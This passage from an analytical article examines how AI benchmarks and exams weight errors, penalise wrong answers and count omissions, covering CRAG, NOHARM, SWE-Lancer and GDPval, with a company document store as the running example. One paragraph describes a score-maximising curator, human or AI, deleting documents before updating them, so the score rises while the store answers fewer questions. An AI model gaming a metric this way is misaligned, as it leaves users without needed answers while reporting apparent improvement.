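| Composite filling | 276 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| Crowns and similar work | 160 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| **Total** | 711 | 4 | 22 | 5 |

Without the rule, 9 attempts would have failed because of minor errors instead of 31. The rule alone accounts for 71% of the failures, although removing it would have raised the pass rate only from 95.6% to 98.7%. In the fourth exam, on root canals, the organisers classed every error as critical, and 35 of 171 attempts failed.

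Minor and critical errors were only moderately correlated across the three exams (0.38). For composite fillings the correlation was 0.06, so the number of minor errors was almost no help in predicting whether a candidate would make a critical one. This supports a separate rule for critical errors, since an average of ordinary performance would be a poor substitute.

But the examiners often disagreed. Three examiners normally judged each piece of work, and an error counted only if at least two noted it. Examiners noted 280 critical errors, but only 111 (40%) were confirmed, as were 23% of minor errors. (The paper's text describes all 280 critical errors as confirmed, but its table does not.) Unreliable marking may therefore explain some of the weak correlation, and the study can't show whether the 22 candidates would have harmed patients. Davis-Becker and Buckendahl call it "perilous" to base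 a pass or fail on very few items.

The confirmation rule would also be useful where language models mark an assistant's answers. If each of three markers wrongly fails 5% of good answers, and their mistakes are independent, at least two will fail the same good answer only 0.7% of the time. But the rule also excludes real errors that only one marker detects. A false alarm also does less damage in a document store than in a licensing exam, because it leads to an unnecessary check rather than the loss of someone's career.

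### Clustered ratings, arbitrary minimums and long lists

One objection to importance ratings is that experts may rate almost everything in their field as important, in which case a minimum of 2.5 would exclude very little. On the older outline, three items near the one on blackout are rated 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8, but these are emergency items that had already passed the minimum, so they are weak evidence about ratings across the whole catalog.

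Clustered ratings would do limited harm to this exam because the reserved shares and topic groups determine how many questions a topic gets. At a boiling water plant with 20 topics in each of the two emergency groups, every topic in the first group gets a question on the operators' exam, while each topic in the second has a 30% chance. Clustering would matter more if the ratings served as scoring weights. An item rated 4.6 would count only 1.8 times as much as one rated 2.5, even if an error on the higher-rated item did thousands of times as much damage.

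The exact minimum is also arbitrary. An item rated 2.4 is normally excluded, while one rated 2.5 is as likely to be selected as the most important item in its category. The NRC's exceptions reduce this problem. For a document store, however, a minimum based on the cost of a single error would remove the password question, even though its errors could add up to 200,000 euros a year. Reweighting couldn't correct the score afterwards, because there would be no answer to that question to count. It is safer to use a minimum to decide which questions are mandatory, and to keep the others in the set with their usual weights.

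Limits for critical tasks can be less arbitrary. The NRC prefers limits tied to consequences, such as the point at which the plant loses a safety function. For a document store, an answer would cross the equivalent limit if it omitted a step needed to shut off the gas.

Ratings also apply only to the jobs the raters had in mind. For new types of reactor, NRC staff decided that the existing exam guidelines would need exemptions and substantial changes, and wanted to let each plant use its own job analysis. A company that copied another's list of critical questions would probably need to revise it too.

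Finally, a long mandatory list can make passing mostly a matter of luck. The table shows an assistant's chance of passing if it has a 98% chance of answering each mandatory question correctly and its errors are independent.

| Mandatory questions | All must be right | One error allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 99.6% |
| 10 | 82% | 98% |
| 50 | 36% | 74% |
| 100 | 13% | 40% |

A long list also leaves a curator little choice about what to repair first, and can increase expected loss by taking time away from common questions. The NRC tells exam authors to consider difficulty and fairness when deciding how many critical tasks to include in simulator scenarios.

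If a long list is too hard to pass, shortening it is better than allowing one error, because that error could be on the gas shutdown question. The NRC's conditions for critical tasks can help keep the list short. The gas shutdown question meets them if it describes a specific leak, the correct procedure is known, and a marker can check each step of the answer. A requirement to "handle safety questions well" does not meet them, because two markers could reasonably disagree about whether an assistant had done so.

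## Benchmarks that charge for wrong answers

An employee who asks an assistant how to shut off the gas will ask someone else if it admits it doesn't know, but may follow a procedure it invents. Most AI benchmarks give both responses zero. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, reviewed ten benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for admitting uncertainty. They argue that this encourages models to guess, because a guess sometimes earns a point and "I don't know" never does.

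Subtracting points for wrong answers removes much of this incentive. CRAG, a question-answering benchmark from Meta, subtracts the same amount for every wrong answer. A penalty like this can make it worthwhile for a curator to delete a document. NOHARM, a medical benchmark, weights errors by severity and also counts the harm of leaving something out, which gives some idea of the harm a deletion may cause.

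### When to answer and when to abstain

Suppose a correct answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −k. If an answer has a chance q of being right, its expected score is

q − k × (1 − q)

This is above zero, the score for abstaining, only if

q > k / (1 + k)

The table shows this threshold for four penalties, and the expected score of an answer that has a 70% chance of being right.

| Penalty k | Answer if the chance of being right exceeds | Expected score at 70% |
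|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.7 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.4 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −2.0 |

Kalai and colleagues start from the threshold instead. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds t, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. This is the same rule, since k = t/(1 − t) gives t = k/(1 + k). (Their paper gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but the formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to 67%.)

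They want the instructions to state the threshold because how cautious a model should be depends on the penalty. If the penalty is unstated, a cautious model does well when it is high and badly when it is low. Some exams for people, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have also subtracted points for wrong answers and told candidates so.

The rule works only if the assistant can estimate how likely it is to be right. An assistant that puts its confidence at 95% but is right 70% of the time will answer at k = 9 and lose an average of 2 points per question. Kalai and colleagues note that models tend to be well calibrated after their initial training, meaning their confidence matches their accuracy, but later training can weaken this. An organisation can check calibration by comparing the assistant's stated confidence with its accuracy on the organisation's own questions.

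### CRAG's single penalty

*CRAG* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) sets k at 1. It has 4,409 questions about finance, sports, music, films and general topics. Human graders give 1 point for a perfect answer, 0.5 for a useful answer with minor errors, 0 for a missing answer and −1 for a wrong one. Missing answers include "I don't know", error messages and requests to clarify the question. Language models used as graders merge the first two grades, so the average score, called truthfulness, is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

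The table shows how two models of the time did on their own and with search, which gave them web pages and facts from a structured database. All figures are percentages.

| System | Right | Wrong | Missing | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo alone | 33.5 | 13.5 | 53.0 | 20.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo with search | 43.6 | 30.1 | 26.3 | 13.4 |
| Llama 3 70B alone | 32.3 | 28.9 | 38.8 | 3.4 |
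| Llama 3 70B with search | 40.6 | 31.6 | 27.8 | 9.1 |

With search, GPT-4 Turbo gave more right answers, but its truthfulness fell. It attempted an extra 26.7% of the questions, which raised right answers by 10.1 percentage points and wrong answers by 16.6. Only 38% of the net increase in answers was right, less than the 50% needed to break even at a penalty of k = 1. Search would have improved the model's score at any penalty below about 0.6. It improved Llama 3's score at any penalty up to about 3, because it added few wrong answers.

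Yang and colleagues' prompts told the models to say "I don't know" when uncertain but did not mention the penalty for wrong answers. GPT-4 Turbo might have declined to answer more often if the prompts had stated how large the penalty was.

The table shows that with k = 1 and zero for abstaining, an assistant that refused every question would have scored higher than five of the eight models that Yang and colleagues tested without search, and six of the eight with search. These models are long out of date, but the problem affects any benchmark of this kind.

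In mid-2024 they also tested five commercial products, this time with human graders. The table shows the scores recalculated with penalties of 0 and 9. In the last column, the penalty stays at 1, but each type of question, such as comparisons or simple facts, is weighted by its share of real traffic.

| Product | Wrong | Missing | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 9 | k = 1, traffic weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
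| Copilot Pro | 17.9 | 7.8 | 68.5 | 50.6 | −92.7 | 60.5 |
| Gemini Advanced | 16.6 | 12.5 | 65.9 | 49.3 | −83.6 | 59.3 |
| ChatGPT Plus | 25.0 | 1.9 | 66.5 | 41.5 | −158.6 | 41.8 |
| Meta's smart-glasses assistant | 16.0 | 21.8 | 57.4 | 41.4 | −86.7 | 50.5 |
| Perplexity | 25.3 | 10.1 | 60.2 | 34.9 | −167.5 | 45.9 |

Meta's assistant, which declined the most questions, comes last with no penalty, nearly ties for third at k = 1 and comes second at k = 9. The k = 9 column is a little unfair because the products might have declined more often under that penalty. Traffic weights also move ChatGPT Plus from third to last, because its score hardly changes while the others gain 9 to 11 points. The penalty and the scoring weights are therefore separate decisions, and either can change which product a company would buy.

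### Popular and obscure subjects

Yang and colleagues built 1,984 of their questions by filling templates with the names of subjects such as people, companies and films. They chose nearly equal numbers of popular, less popular and obscure subjects, which gave 661, 658 and 665 questions. A popular subject can still appear in a question that hardly anyone asks.

Without search, GPT-4 Turbo had a truthfulness score of 21% on popular subjects, 11% on less popular ones and 8% on obscure ones. Search lowered the score on popular subjects to 17% but raised the other two to 18% and 14%. With equal weight for each group, search raised the average by 3 points. But if popular subjects made up more than about 62% of use, with the rest split evenly, search would have lowered the average weighted by use.

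These differences may partly reflect chance. Each group has only about 200 questions, so each score has a standard error of roughly 5 points. The groups also leave out the 55% of the benchmark's questions that annotators wrote with the help of web searches. The fall in GPT-4 Turbo's overall truthfulness must have come mostly from those questions.

Kalai and colleagues give a reason to expect lower scores on obscure subjects. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can learn them only from its training text. The researchers show mathematically that if, say, a fifth of these facts appear exactly once in that text, the model should get at least about a fifth of them wrong after initial training. The location of a company's gas valve probably doesn't appear in the training text, so the assistant depends entirely on the company's documents.

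### The weights in the KDD Cup

CRAG was the basis of a contest at the 2024 KDD Cup, an annual data-mining competition. Meta (2024) announced on the contest's website that it would weight questions by the popularity of their type and of their subject, and would not disclose the weights. The organisers' later account, Meta & AIcrowd's *Final Evaluation Process & Team Scores*, describes weights for each type of question, derived from user interactions with a real question-answering service, and equal weights for the five domains. It doesn't mention the popularity of subjects, so it is unclear whether the organisers used that as well. The winning team, db3, scored 28.4%, 42.7% and 47.8% in the three tasks, which gave contestants successively more material to search.

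Undisclosed weights don't affect when a system should answer. A question's weight multiplies its score whether the answer is right, wrong or missing, so the threshold for answering stays at 50%. Hiding the weights does make it harder for contestants to concentrate on the question types that count most. A company could hide its weights from a curator for the same reason, but then the curator wouldn't know which repairs were most valuable.

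### Removing an outdated document

Suppose the assistant answers correctly 40% of the time when it has an outdated document and abstains without it. If the document is kept, the assistant scores an average of 0.4 − 0.6 × k per question. The table compares this with removing the document and with updating it so that every answer is right.

| Action | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 0.4 | −0.2 | −5.0 |
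| Remove | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Update | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Without a penalty, even a very unreliable document is worth keeping, because it sometimes produces a right answer. Removing it becomes better once the penalty k exceeds two thirds. The same effect appears in GPT-4 Turbo's results, where search material turned abstentions into answers, most of them wrong.

Updating is always better than removing, but it takes longer. If an update takes an hour and a removal five minutes, a curator can remove twelve such documents in the time it takes to update one. At k = 1, the twelve removals add 2.4 points and the update adds 1.2. At k = 9, the removals add 60 points and the update adds 6. A curator with limited time, human or AI, who wants only to raise the score would therefore delete first, and the store would answer fewer and fewer questions as its score rose. A higher penalty makes deleting first more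 attractive.

The calculation also assumes that the assistant abstains once the document is gone, but it may answer wrongly instead. In Yang and colleagues' results without search, GPT-4 Turbo still gave wrong answers to 13.5% of questions, and Llama 2 7B, a much smaller model, gave wrong answers to 78.4% and abstained on only 6.7%. An assistant might also find another outdated document. Before deleting anything, a curator should hide the document from the search step and rerun the questions, including others that might depend on it.

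A document with an average accuracy of 40% may still be worth keeping in part. For example, it might cover ten questions and always answer four correctly and the other six incorrectly. If the curator deletes only the parts behind the six wrong answers, the average score is 0.4 whatever the penalty, compared with 0 for deleting the whole document.

### Harm from omission in NOHARM

A score of zero for abstaining treats every unanswered question as equally harmless. This is wrong in medicine, where failing to order a test can delay the diagnosis of a serious illness. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) counts such omissions as errors.

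The benchmark uses 100 real cases, ten from each of ten specialties, in which a primary care doctor asked a specialist for written advice. Each case has a list of possible actions, such as ordering a blood test or starting a drug, with 4,249 actions in all. Three doctors from a panel of 29 independently rated each action on a nine-point scale, which covers both the harm of taking an inappropriate action and the harm of omitting an appropriate one. An error counts as severe only if all the raters considered it severe, so the results probably understate how often at least one specialist would be seriously concerned.

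In the first version, from December 2025, 31 language models made severe errors in about 9% to 22% of cases. Omissions made up 76.6% of these errors. A 2026 revision added 1,000 variants of the cases and tested 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources. The rate of severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and omissions accounted for over 80% of severe errors. The clinical tools did better than the general models. Doximity, which sells a competing product, says in *Which AI gives the safest medical advice* that the comparison includes the recent models GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, and claims that its product beat both.

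The lower minimum in the revision doesn't necessarily mean that models improved, because the systems, prompts and cases also changed. Results on variants of the same case are strongly correlated, at 0.5 to 0.85, so 1,100 tasks give only about as much precision as 115 to 185 independent ones.

The rating list itself accounts for part of the large share of omissions. In the first version, omissions made up 63.9% of the severe errors made by a program that recommended actions at random. The models' share was 76.6%, which is 12.7 percentage points above the random program's share, compared with 26.6 points above an even split.

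Wu and colleagues also scored an imaginary adviser that only reassures the patient and recommends no tests or treatment. In the revision, it could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any of the AI systems. On CRAG, an adviser that answered nothing would score zero, which is higher than many real models would score.

However, false reassurance is worse than abstention, because a patient who is told that nothing is wrong may be less likely to look for another doctor than one who hears "I don't know". Similarly, most omissions in NOHARM are missing items in an answer that otherwise looks complete. The figures are therefore closer to the harm caused when a curator deletes one of several documents that an answer depends on than to the harm caused by an honest abstention. If the curator deletes the page showing where the gas valves are, the assistant may still give evacuation advice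 from a general safety page, and the employee may not realise that the most important step is missing.

Too much caution can also cause harm. In the first version, Wu and colleagues measured each model's selectivity, meaning how rarely it recommended actions of doubtful value. Models with intermediate selectivity were the safest. Prompting that made GPT-5 less selective improved its safety, but prompting that had the same effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was already less selective, made it less safe. A single instruction to be more careful would therefore make some assistants safer and others less safe.

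*IatroBench* (2026) measures omissions directly, on a scale from 0 (best) to 4 (worst). On nine scenarios about harm reduction, GPT-5.2 averaged 1.8 and Claude Opus 0.7. GPT-5.2 scored 4 on one of them. Most of these scores come from a single response, so the gap between the models is uncertain, but a benchmark that gave zero for every refusal would not detect this kind of harm.

### How NOHARM combines errors

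The revised benchmark gives mild, moderate and severe harms weights of 1, 8 and 24. It uses them to calculate precision, which falls when a system recommends harmful actions, and recall, the weighted share of appropriate actions that it recommends. The final score is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A system that recommends nothing has a recall of zero and gets the lowest possible score, so it can't do well by staying silent.

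Wu and colleagues chose the weights 1, 8 and 24 because they were the lowest at which small changes hardly affected the ranking of models. This makes the leaderboard stable, but it doesn't show that a severe error does 24 times as much damage as a mild one, and the true ratio could be far higher.

The first version had a separate safety score that added up the weighted errors in each case but capped the total at the weight of one severe error. The cap prevents a few disastrous cases from dominating the average. But once a system makes one severe error in a case, a second does not change the score, even though it could harm the patient just as much.

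NOHARM also leaves out frequency. Doctors selected the cases for their detail and clinical significance, and each case counts equally. Wu and colleagues warn against reading the results as rates of harm in real practice. To estimate its expected loss, a hospital would need to reweight the cases by how often its own doctors ask about each kind of problem.

### Setting a penalty for each question

One penalty for all questions is easy to explain, but it assumes that the cost of a wrong answer is always the same multiple of the cost of an abstention. If a wrong answer costs c and an abstention costs a, while a right answer costs nothing, the assistant should answer when its expected loss is smaller than a:

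(1 − q) × c < a, so q > 1 − a/c

This matches the earlier threshold if

k = c/a − 1

With a penalty k of 1, a wrong answer is twice as bad as an abstention, and with a penalty of 9 it is ten times as bad. If an abstention is worse than a wrong answer, k is negative and the assistant should always answer.

For the password question, c is €10, and k is 1 if an employee who gets no answer spends €5 worth of time calling the help desk. For the gas leak, c is €1 million, and k is 9 if an abstention delays the shutdown and costs €100,000 on average. The table shows what happens if an assistant that is 80% sure of each answer follows the wrong penalty.

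| Question | Right penalty | Expected loss if it answers | Loss if it abstains | Result of using the other penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password reset | 1 | €2 | €5 | Abstains, and loses €3 more each time |
| Gas-leak shutdown | 9 | €200,000 | €100,000 | Answers, and loses €100,000 more each time |

The extra €3 per question adds up to €60,000 a year across 20,000 password questions. A high penalty for every question is therefore a risky default, because it would make the assistant useless for common questions where a mistake does little harm.

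Setting a separate penalty for each question also changes the scoring weight. If right answers score 1, abstentions 0 and wrong answers −k, the loss from a response with score s is a × (1 − s), so the weight that matches expected loss is f × a instead of f × c. In the example, both questions get a weight of 100,000. A wrong answer then counts as a loss of €200,000 a year for passwords and €1 million for the gas leak, the correct ratio of 1 to 5. Combining these penalties with a weight of f × c would count the stakes twice and change the ratio to 1 to 25. A tester who wants to keep f × c can score right answers as 1, wrong ones as 0 and abstentions as 1 − a/c, which is 0.5 for the password question and 0.9 for the gas leak.

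Kalai and colleagues agree that penalties would ideally reflect real harm, but they consider this impractical because harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. This is a serious obstacle for a public benchmark but a smaller one for a company, which knows who uses its assistant and what for. The company could start with three or four classes of question instead of estimating the harm from each question separately.

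Finding people to rate the harm is still expensive. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) proposes using several language models as a jury for medical answers, because annotation by doctors doesn't scale. For company documents, such a jury could produce a first list of dangerous questions, but it would lack facts about the company, such as the cost of an hour of lost production or whether anyone on the night shift can shut off the gas without instructions.

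The cost of an abstention can determine whether to remove a document. If the outdated gas procedure is right 40% of the time, keeping it has an expected loss of €600,000 per leak. Removing it reduces the loss to €100,000 if an engineer is on call and the assistant reliably abstains. If the document is the only source of the procedure and an abstention costs €700,000, removing it increases the expected loss. In both cases an update could avoid the entire €600,000 loss, so the curator should update the document first, even if a dozen deletions would add more points.

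## Freelance software tasks weighted by price

Estimating the harm of each wrong answer is slow, but many tasks already have prices. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark that OpenAI released in February 2025, consists of programming jobs that a company paid freelancers to do, and its scoring weights each job in proportion to the payment.

### How SWE-Lancer turns payments into a score

*Introducing the SWE-Lancer benchmark* (Miserendino, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 1,400 tasks from the freelance site Upwork, worth $1 million in total. According to Discover Magazine's *Can AI Coding Systems Earn $1 Million as Freelancers?*, there are 1,488 tasks, all from Expensify, which makes expense-management software. In about half of them, the model writes code to fix a bug or add a feature. In the other half, the management tasks, it chooses the best of several proposals that freelancers submitted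 for a job.

Coding tasks have end-to-end tests, which imitate what a user does in the finished program. In one task, the bug made a user's picture differ from page to page, and the test involved logging in, uploading a picture and interacting with another account, according to The Decoder. Experienced engineers verified each test three times. A management task counts as solved if the model picks the same proposal as the original manager.

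If v is the price of a task and s is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the model's earnings are Σ(v × s). Dividing the earnings by the total price of all tasks gives the weighted score S with w = v.

The average task price is about $670. Miserendino and colleagues give the range as $50 to $32,000, while Expensify, which paid the freelancers, puts the lowest payment at $250. This disagreement hardly affects the score, because cheap tasks have so little weight. The $32,000 task affects it far more, because it is 0.07% of the tasks but 3.2% of the money, as much as 640 fixes at $50.

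### Why a third of the tasks earned 40% of the money

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best of the three models OpenAI tested. According to the Engineering Enablement newsletter article *Can LLMs earn $1M from real freelance coding work?*, it solved 33.7% of the tasks and earned about $403,000, or 40.3% of the money available. The tasks it solved therefore paid about $800 on average and those it failed about $600, which is surprising if higher prices indicate harder work.

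Management tasks probably explain this result. Sonnet solved 47% of them but only 21.1% of the coding tasks. Management tasks make up about 49% of all tasks, but they would have to account for about 74% of the money to produce this result if price made no difference to Sonnet's success within either type. Their actual share of the money could be smaller if Sonnet did better on the more expensive tasks within a type.

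Results for the other two models also suggest that management tasks contributed much of the earnings. The table combines figures from Ben's Bites' *SWE-Lancer*.

| Model | Money earned | Share of the money | Bug fixes solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $403,000 | 40.3% | 28.4% |
| o1 | $380,000 | 38.0% | 19.2% |
| GPT-4o | $304,000 | 30.4% | 9.6% |

Sonnet solved three times the share of bug fixes that GPT-4o did but earned only a third more. GPT-4o also solved none of the new-feature tasks, so most of its earnings probably came from choosing between proposals.

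The prices attached to management tasks appear to be what freelancers received for doing the jobs, but choosing a proposal takes much less work than carrying it out. Choosing is also easier to get right by luck, since a random pick from four proposals would be correct a quarter of the time. A company could make the same mistake if it weighted a question about who approves a contract by the contract's value.

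### Later results

Since the original 2025 scores, OpenAI has reported results mainly for the coding tasks in SWE-Lancer Diamond, the public part of the benchmark. In August 2025, GPT-5 earned $112,000 on them, compared with $86,000 for o3 and $34,000 for GPT-4.1, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025). In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 81.4%, compared with 76.0% for GPT-5.2-Codex and 74.6% for GPT-5.2, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026). OpenAI revised the tasks in July 2025 so that models no longer needed internet access, which makes comparisons with the original scores unreliable.

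The 2026 announcement does not specify whether its percentages are of tasks or of money. On the full benchmark, these two measures differed by 6.6 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, more than the gap between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.2-Codex. They may be closer on coding tasks alone, but a reader still needs to know which measure a score uses.

### GDPval weights the selection but not the score

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of office and professional work, instead starts with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. Within these, it covers the occupations with the highest total pay among those done mostly on a computer. Workers in these 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, at least 30 for each occupation.

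The main results use 220 tasks, five from each occupation. Other professionals compared a model's work with a human expert's without being told which was which. Each task had nine such comparisons per model, so every task and every occupation counts equally in the win rate. Economic size affects which occupations are in the benchmark but not how much weight each one has.

The best model in 2025, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or outperformed the expert in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4* later reported 83.0% for GPT-5.4, up from 70.9% for GPT-5.2.

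Patwardhan and colleagues also gave each task a dollar value by multiplying the hours an expert would need by the occupation's median hourly wage, but they did not use this value in the win rate. Using it would probably have lowered the 2025 scores, since models did best on tasks that took an expert less than two hours and worse as tasks got longer.

*Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of how much work AI systems produce per unit of energy, reweights the 220 tasks. It notes that equal weights reflect the sampling design rather than the size of each sector, and bases its benchmark weights on GDP. Wages enter only once, through the value of the work. Weighting occupations by total wages as well would count pay twice. If two tasks each take ten hours, at $20 and $60 an hour, the second is worth three times as much as the first. Multiplying by the wage again would give it nine times the weight.

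### Time and price can rank models differently

Several benchmarks from 2026 put a value on individual tasks. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a project of the Chinese technology company Baidu, provides the clearest comparison of weights. The researchers collected 100 office tasks, such as editing a presentation or a spreadsheet, recorded how long junior workers took to complete each one, and estimated what it would cost on the open market. On average, the tasks took 2.32 hours and had an estimated cost of $6.86.

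The reported weighted scores seem to be totals of hours and dollars rather than percentages, since some exceed 100. The table shows them recalculated as shares of the totals for all tasks, which are 232 hours and $686.

| | Equal weights | Weighted by time | Weighted by price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human attempt | 27.8% | 23.4% | 21.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 17.9% | 13.0% | 13.6% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 17.5% | 14.9% | 15.5% |
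| Kimi K2.6 | 17.0% | 13.5% | 14.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14.5% | 11.7% | 11.6% |
| MiniMax M3 | 13.8% | 13.3% | 11.2% |

Every score falls when longer or more expensive tasks count more, which fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that both people and models did worse on longer tasks. GLM-5.2 drops from first place under equal weights to fourth when tasks are weighted by time and third when they are weighted by price. MiniMax M3 is last under equal weights and by price but third by time. A company weighting by "economic value" would therefore still have to choose between time and price. With only 100 tasks, the smaller gaps between models could easily be due to chance.

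The prices are partly guesses. About 20% of the tasks had a price from someone who had bought similar work online. For the rest, Zhou and colleagues averaged three experts' estimates, after discarding a high or low estimate far from the other two. If the estimates were $5, $6 and $20, they would drop the $20 and set the price at $5.50. This is a sensible way to remove careless answers, but it would be a bad way to estimate stakes, because the expert with the high figure might be the only one who knows what happens when the task goes wrong.

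Other benchmarks calculate a task's price from the labour it requires. $OneMillion-Bench, as described in *JobBench* (2026), values each of 400 tasks by multiplying the hours a senior expert would need by the market wage. *JobBench* itself selects 35 occupations partly by which duties workers would like to hand over to AI, so it gives some weight to what users want. *AlphaEval* (2026) has a language model list the roles and hours a task requires, and experts then correct the list. It multiplies US wages by 1.3 to cover benefits such as health insurance, and uses a range of wages to give each task a range of values. A company could check whether its ranking of systems is the same at the low and high values.

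*Diagon* (2026), a simulated market in which AI agents trade work, sets a task's reward at five times the cost of running a reference model on it, divided by that model's success rate. If a task costs $0.10 to run, its reward is $1 when the model succeeds half the time and $5 when it succeeds a tenth of the time. Using these rewards as scoring weights would favour questions that are expensive and difficult for one model, whether or not anyone needs the answers.

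Published totals need checking. *Can AI Freelancers Compete?* (2025) puts the total value of its benchmark at about $1.6 million, but the benchmark has over 1,100 tasks with an estimated average price of about $306, which comes to roughly $340,000.

### Effective sample size

Weighting by price makes a score less precise when a few tasks are much more expensive than the rest. The effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², discussed earlier for enterprise benchmarks, measures this loss.

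The formula comes from comparing two variances. If the results of n tasks are independent and each has variance σ², a plain average has variance σ² / n, while a weighted average has variance

σ² × Σw² / (Σw)²

The effective sample size is the value of n that makes the two equal.

Suppose a set has nine tasks worth $100 each and one worth $9,100. The weights add up to 10,000 and their squares add up to 82.9 million, so the effective sample size is 100 million / 82.9 million, or about 1.2. A system that solves only the $9,100 task scores 91%, and one that solves only the other nine scores 9%. If a system has a 50% chance of solving each task, the standard error of its score is 46 points, compared with 16 points under equal weights.

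The same calculation works for published benchmarks that report the mean and standard deviation of their task values. If r is the standard deviation divided by the mean, the effective sample size is n / (1 + r²). Weighting GDPval's 220-task subset by dollar value would give an effective sample size of 67. The full set has six times as many tasks (1,320), but its effective sample size would be only about 110, roughly 1.6 times that of the subset, because its task values vary more. One task in the full set is worth $32,029, or 6.2% of the total value.

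The published figures for SWE-Lancer give an upper limit on its effective sample size when tasks are weighted by price. If every task except the $32,000 one had the same price, the effective sample size would be about 600, although the benchmark has 1,488 tasks. The other prices also vary, so the true number must be lower.

A low effective sample size matters when the tasks represent others the system will face later. If the ten tasks in the example were all the work a company would ever need, 91% would be exactly the share of value the system could deliver. But a company normally wants to know how the system will handle next year's work, and one result is weak evidence of that.

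### Capping, grouping and reporting both averages

A cap sets a maximum weight. The table shows its effect on the set of ten tasks, with logarithmic weighting for comparison.

| Weights | Share of the expensive task | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Full price | 91% | 1.2 |
| Capped at $1,000 | 53% | 3.3 |
| Capped at $300 | 25% | 8.0 |
| Logarithm of price, log(1+v) | 18% | 9.3 |
| Equal | 10% | 10 |

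A cap makes the score more precise, but the score no longer estimates the share of value delivered. With a cap of $1,000, failing the expensive task counts as ten times as bad as failing a cheap one, instead of 91 times. A cap makes sense if the highest prices are likely to be errors, or if the main aim is to compare systems reliably. It is unsuitable for the gas leak question, because the high figure is the reason for including it. That question also belongs on a mandatory list, so that capping its weight can't hide a failure.

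Grouping tasks into price bands is better if the company can write more questions. The company measures the success rate in each band and multiplies it by the band's share of the total money. This doesn't help if the top band contains only one task. But if the company can split the $9,100 job into ten independent parts worth $910 each, the top band still has 91% of the weight and the effective sample size rises from 1.2 to about 12. The gain is smaller if the parts tend to succeed or fail together. If there are many expensive tasks to draw from, testers can instead sample them more often and reweight the results, as in software testing.

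Whatever the company chooses, it should report the plain average beside the weighted one. Together, Sonnet's plain average of 33.7% and weighted average of 40.3% show that it did better on expensive tasks. It also helps to report how far the weighted score would move if the result on the most expensive task changed, which is 3.2 points for SWE-Lancer and 91 points for the set of ten. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for office work, says evaluators should state where their weights come from, whether they apply to tasks or to parts of tasks, and how the score is normalised.

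### What a price leaves out

A buyer normally pays no more than a job seems to be worth, so the price is a rough lower limit on the job's value to the buyer, and the gap between the two varies from job to job. The price depends largely on how long the work takes and how few people can do it. One mid-range SWE-Lancer task paid $1,000 for making users' pictures match across pages. That is 20 times the price of a $50 fix, but the mismatched pictures didn't necessarily do 20 times as much harm to the business.

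Prices also depend on who does the work. The office tasks in China cost about $3 per hour of labour, while GDPval's 220 tasks have an average value of about $42 per hour. Wages in the two countries explain only part of this difference, because the Chinese tasks are junior office work and GDPval's are experienced professional work. Still, if a company with offices in several countries weighted questions by wages, it would give the least weight to questions from staff in the country with the lowest wages, even if a wrong answer there did just as much damage.

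The price of writing a document can be almost unrelated to its stakes. If an engineer could write the gas shutdown procedure in two hours at €50 an hour, it would be weighted at €100. A guide to designing presentations that took 20 hours at the same rate would be weighted at €1,000, so a curator using these weights would look after the presentation guide first.

SWE-Lancer also gives a failed task zero, the same as an unattempted one. In a passage quoted in TechTalks' *Claude 3.5 Sonnet outperforms GPT-4o and o1 in software engineering* (2025), the researchers acknowledge that most of the best model's solutions were incorrect and that trustworthy use needs higher reliability. Sonnet failed tasks worth $597,000. If checking and repairing each failed solution cost a client more than about 68% of the task's price, the losses would exceed the $403,000 Sonnet earned. Allowing seven attempts instead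 of one raised o1's success rate from 16.5% to 46.5%, but the client still has to find out which attempt worked.

Expensify's *Getting Started*, a guide for its freelancers, says payment comes at least seven days after a change reaches users. If the change breaks something, the freelancer has to wait for payment until it is repaired. In SWE-Lancer, by contrast, a failed fix scores zero whether it would have changed nothing or broken the program for every customer.

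GDPval's cost estimates have a similar gap, as Patwardhan and colleagues recognise. In one scenario, an expert reviews GPT-5's work and redoes the task if it isn't good enough, which saves about $54 on a task that would otherwise cost $361. However, graders classed roughly 3% of GPT-5's losing attempts, or nearly 2% of all its attempts, as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. If reviewers missed one in ten of these, an average loss of about $30,000 per missed error would cancel the saving.

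### Other measures in money

Incident costs, fines, staff time and revenue at risk reflect the stakes of a wrong answer more closely than the price of the work does, though each can still mislead.

**Incident costs** come from records of what past errors cost in repairs, refunds, lost production and the like. They cover only past events, so the gas leak question has a cost of zero until there is a leak. They can also undervalue good documents. If a clear procedure prevents accidents for five years, the recorded cost of those accidents falls, and a curator may conclude that nobody needs the procedure.

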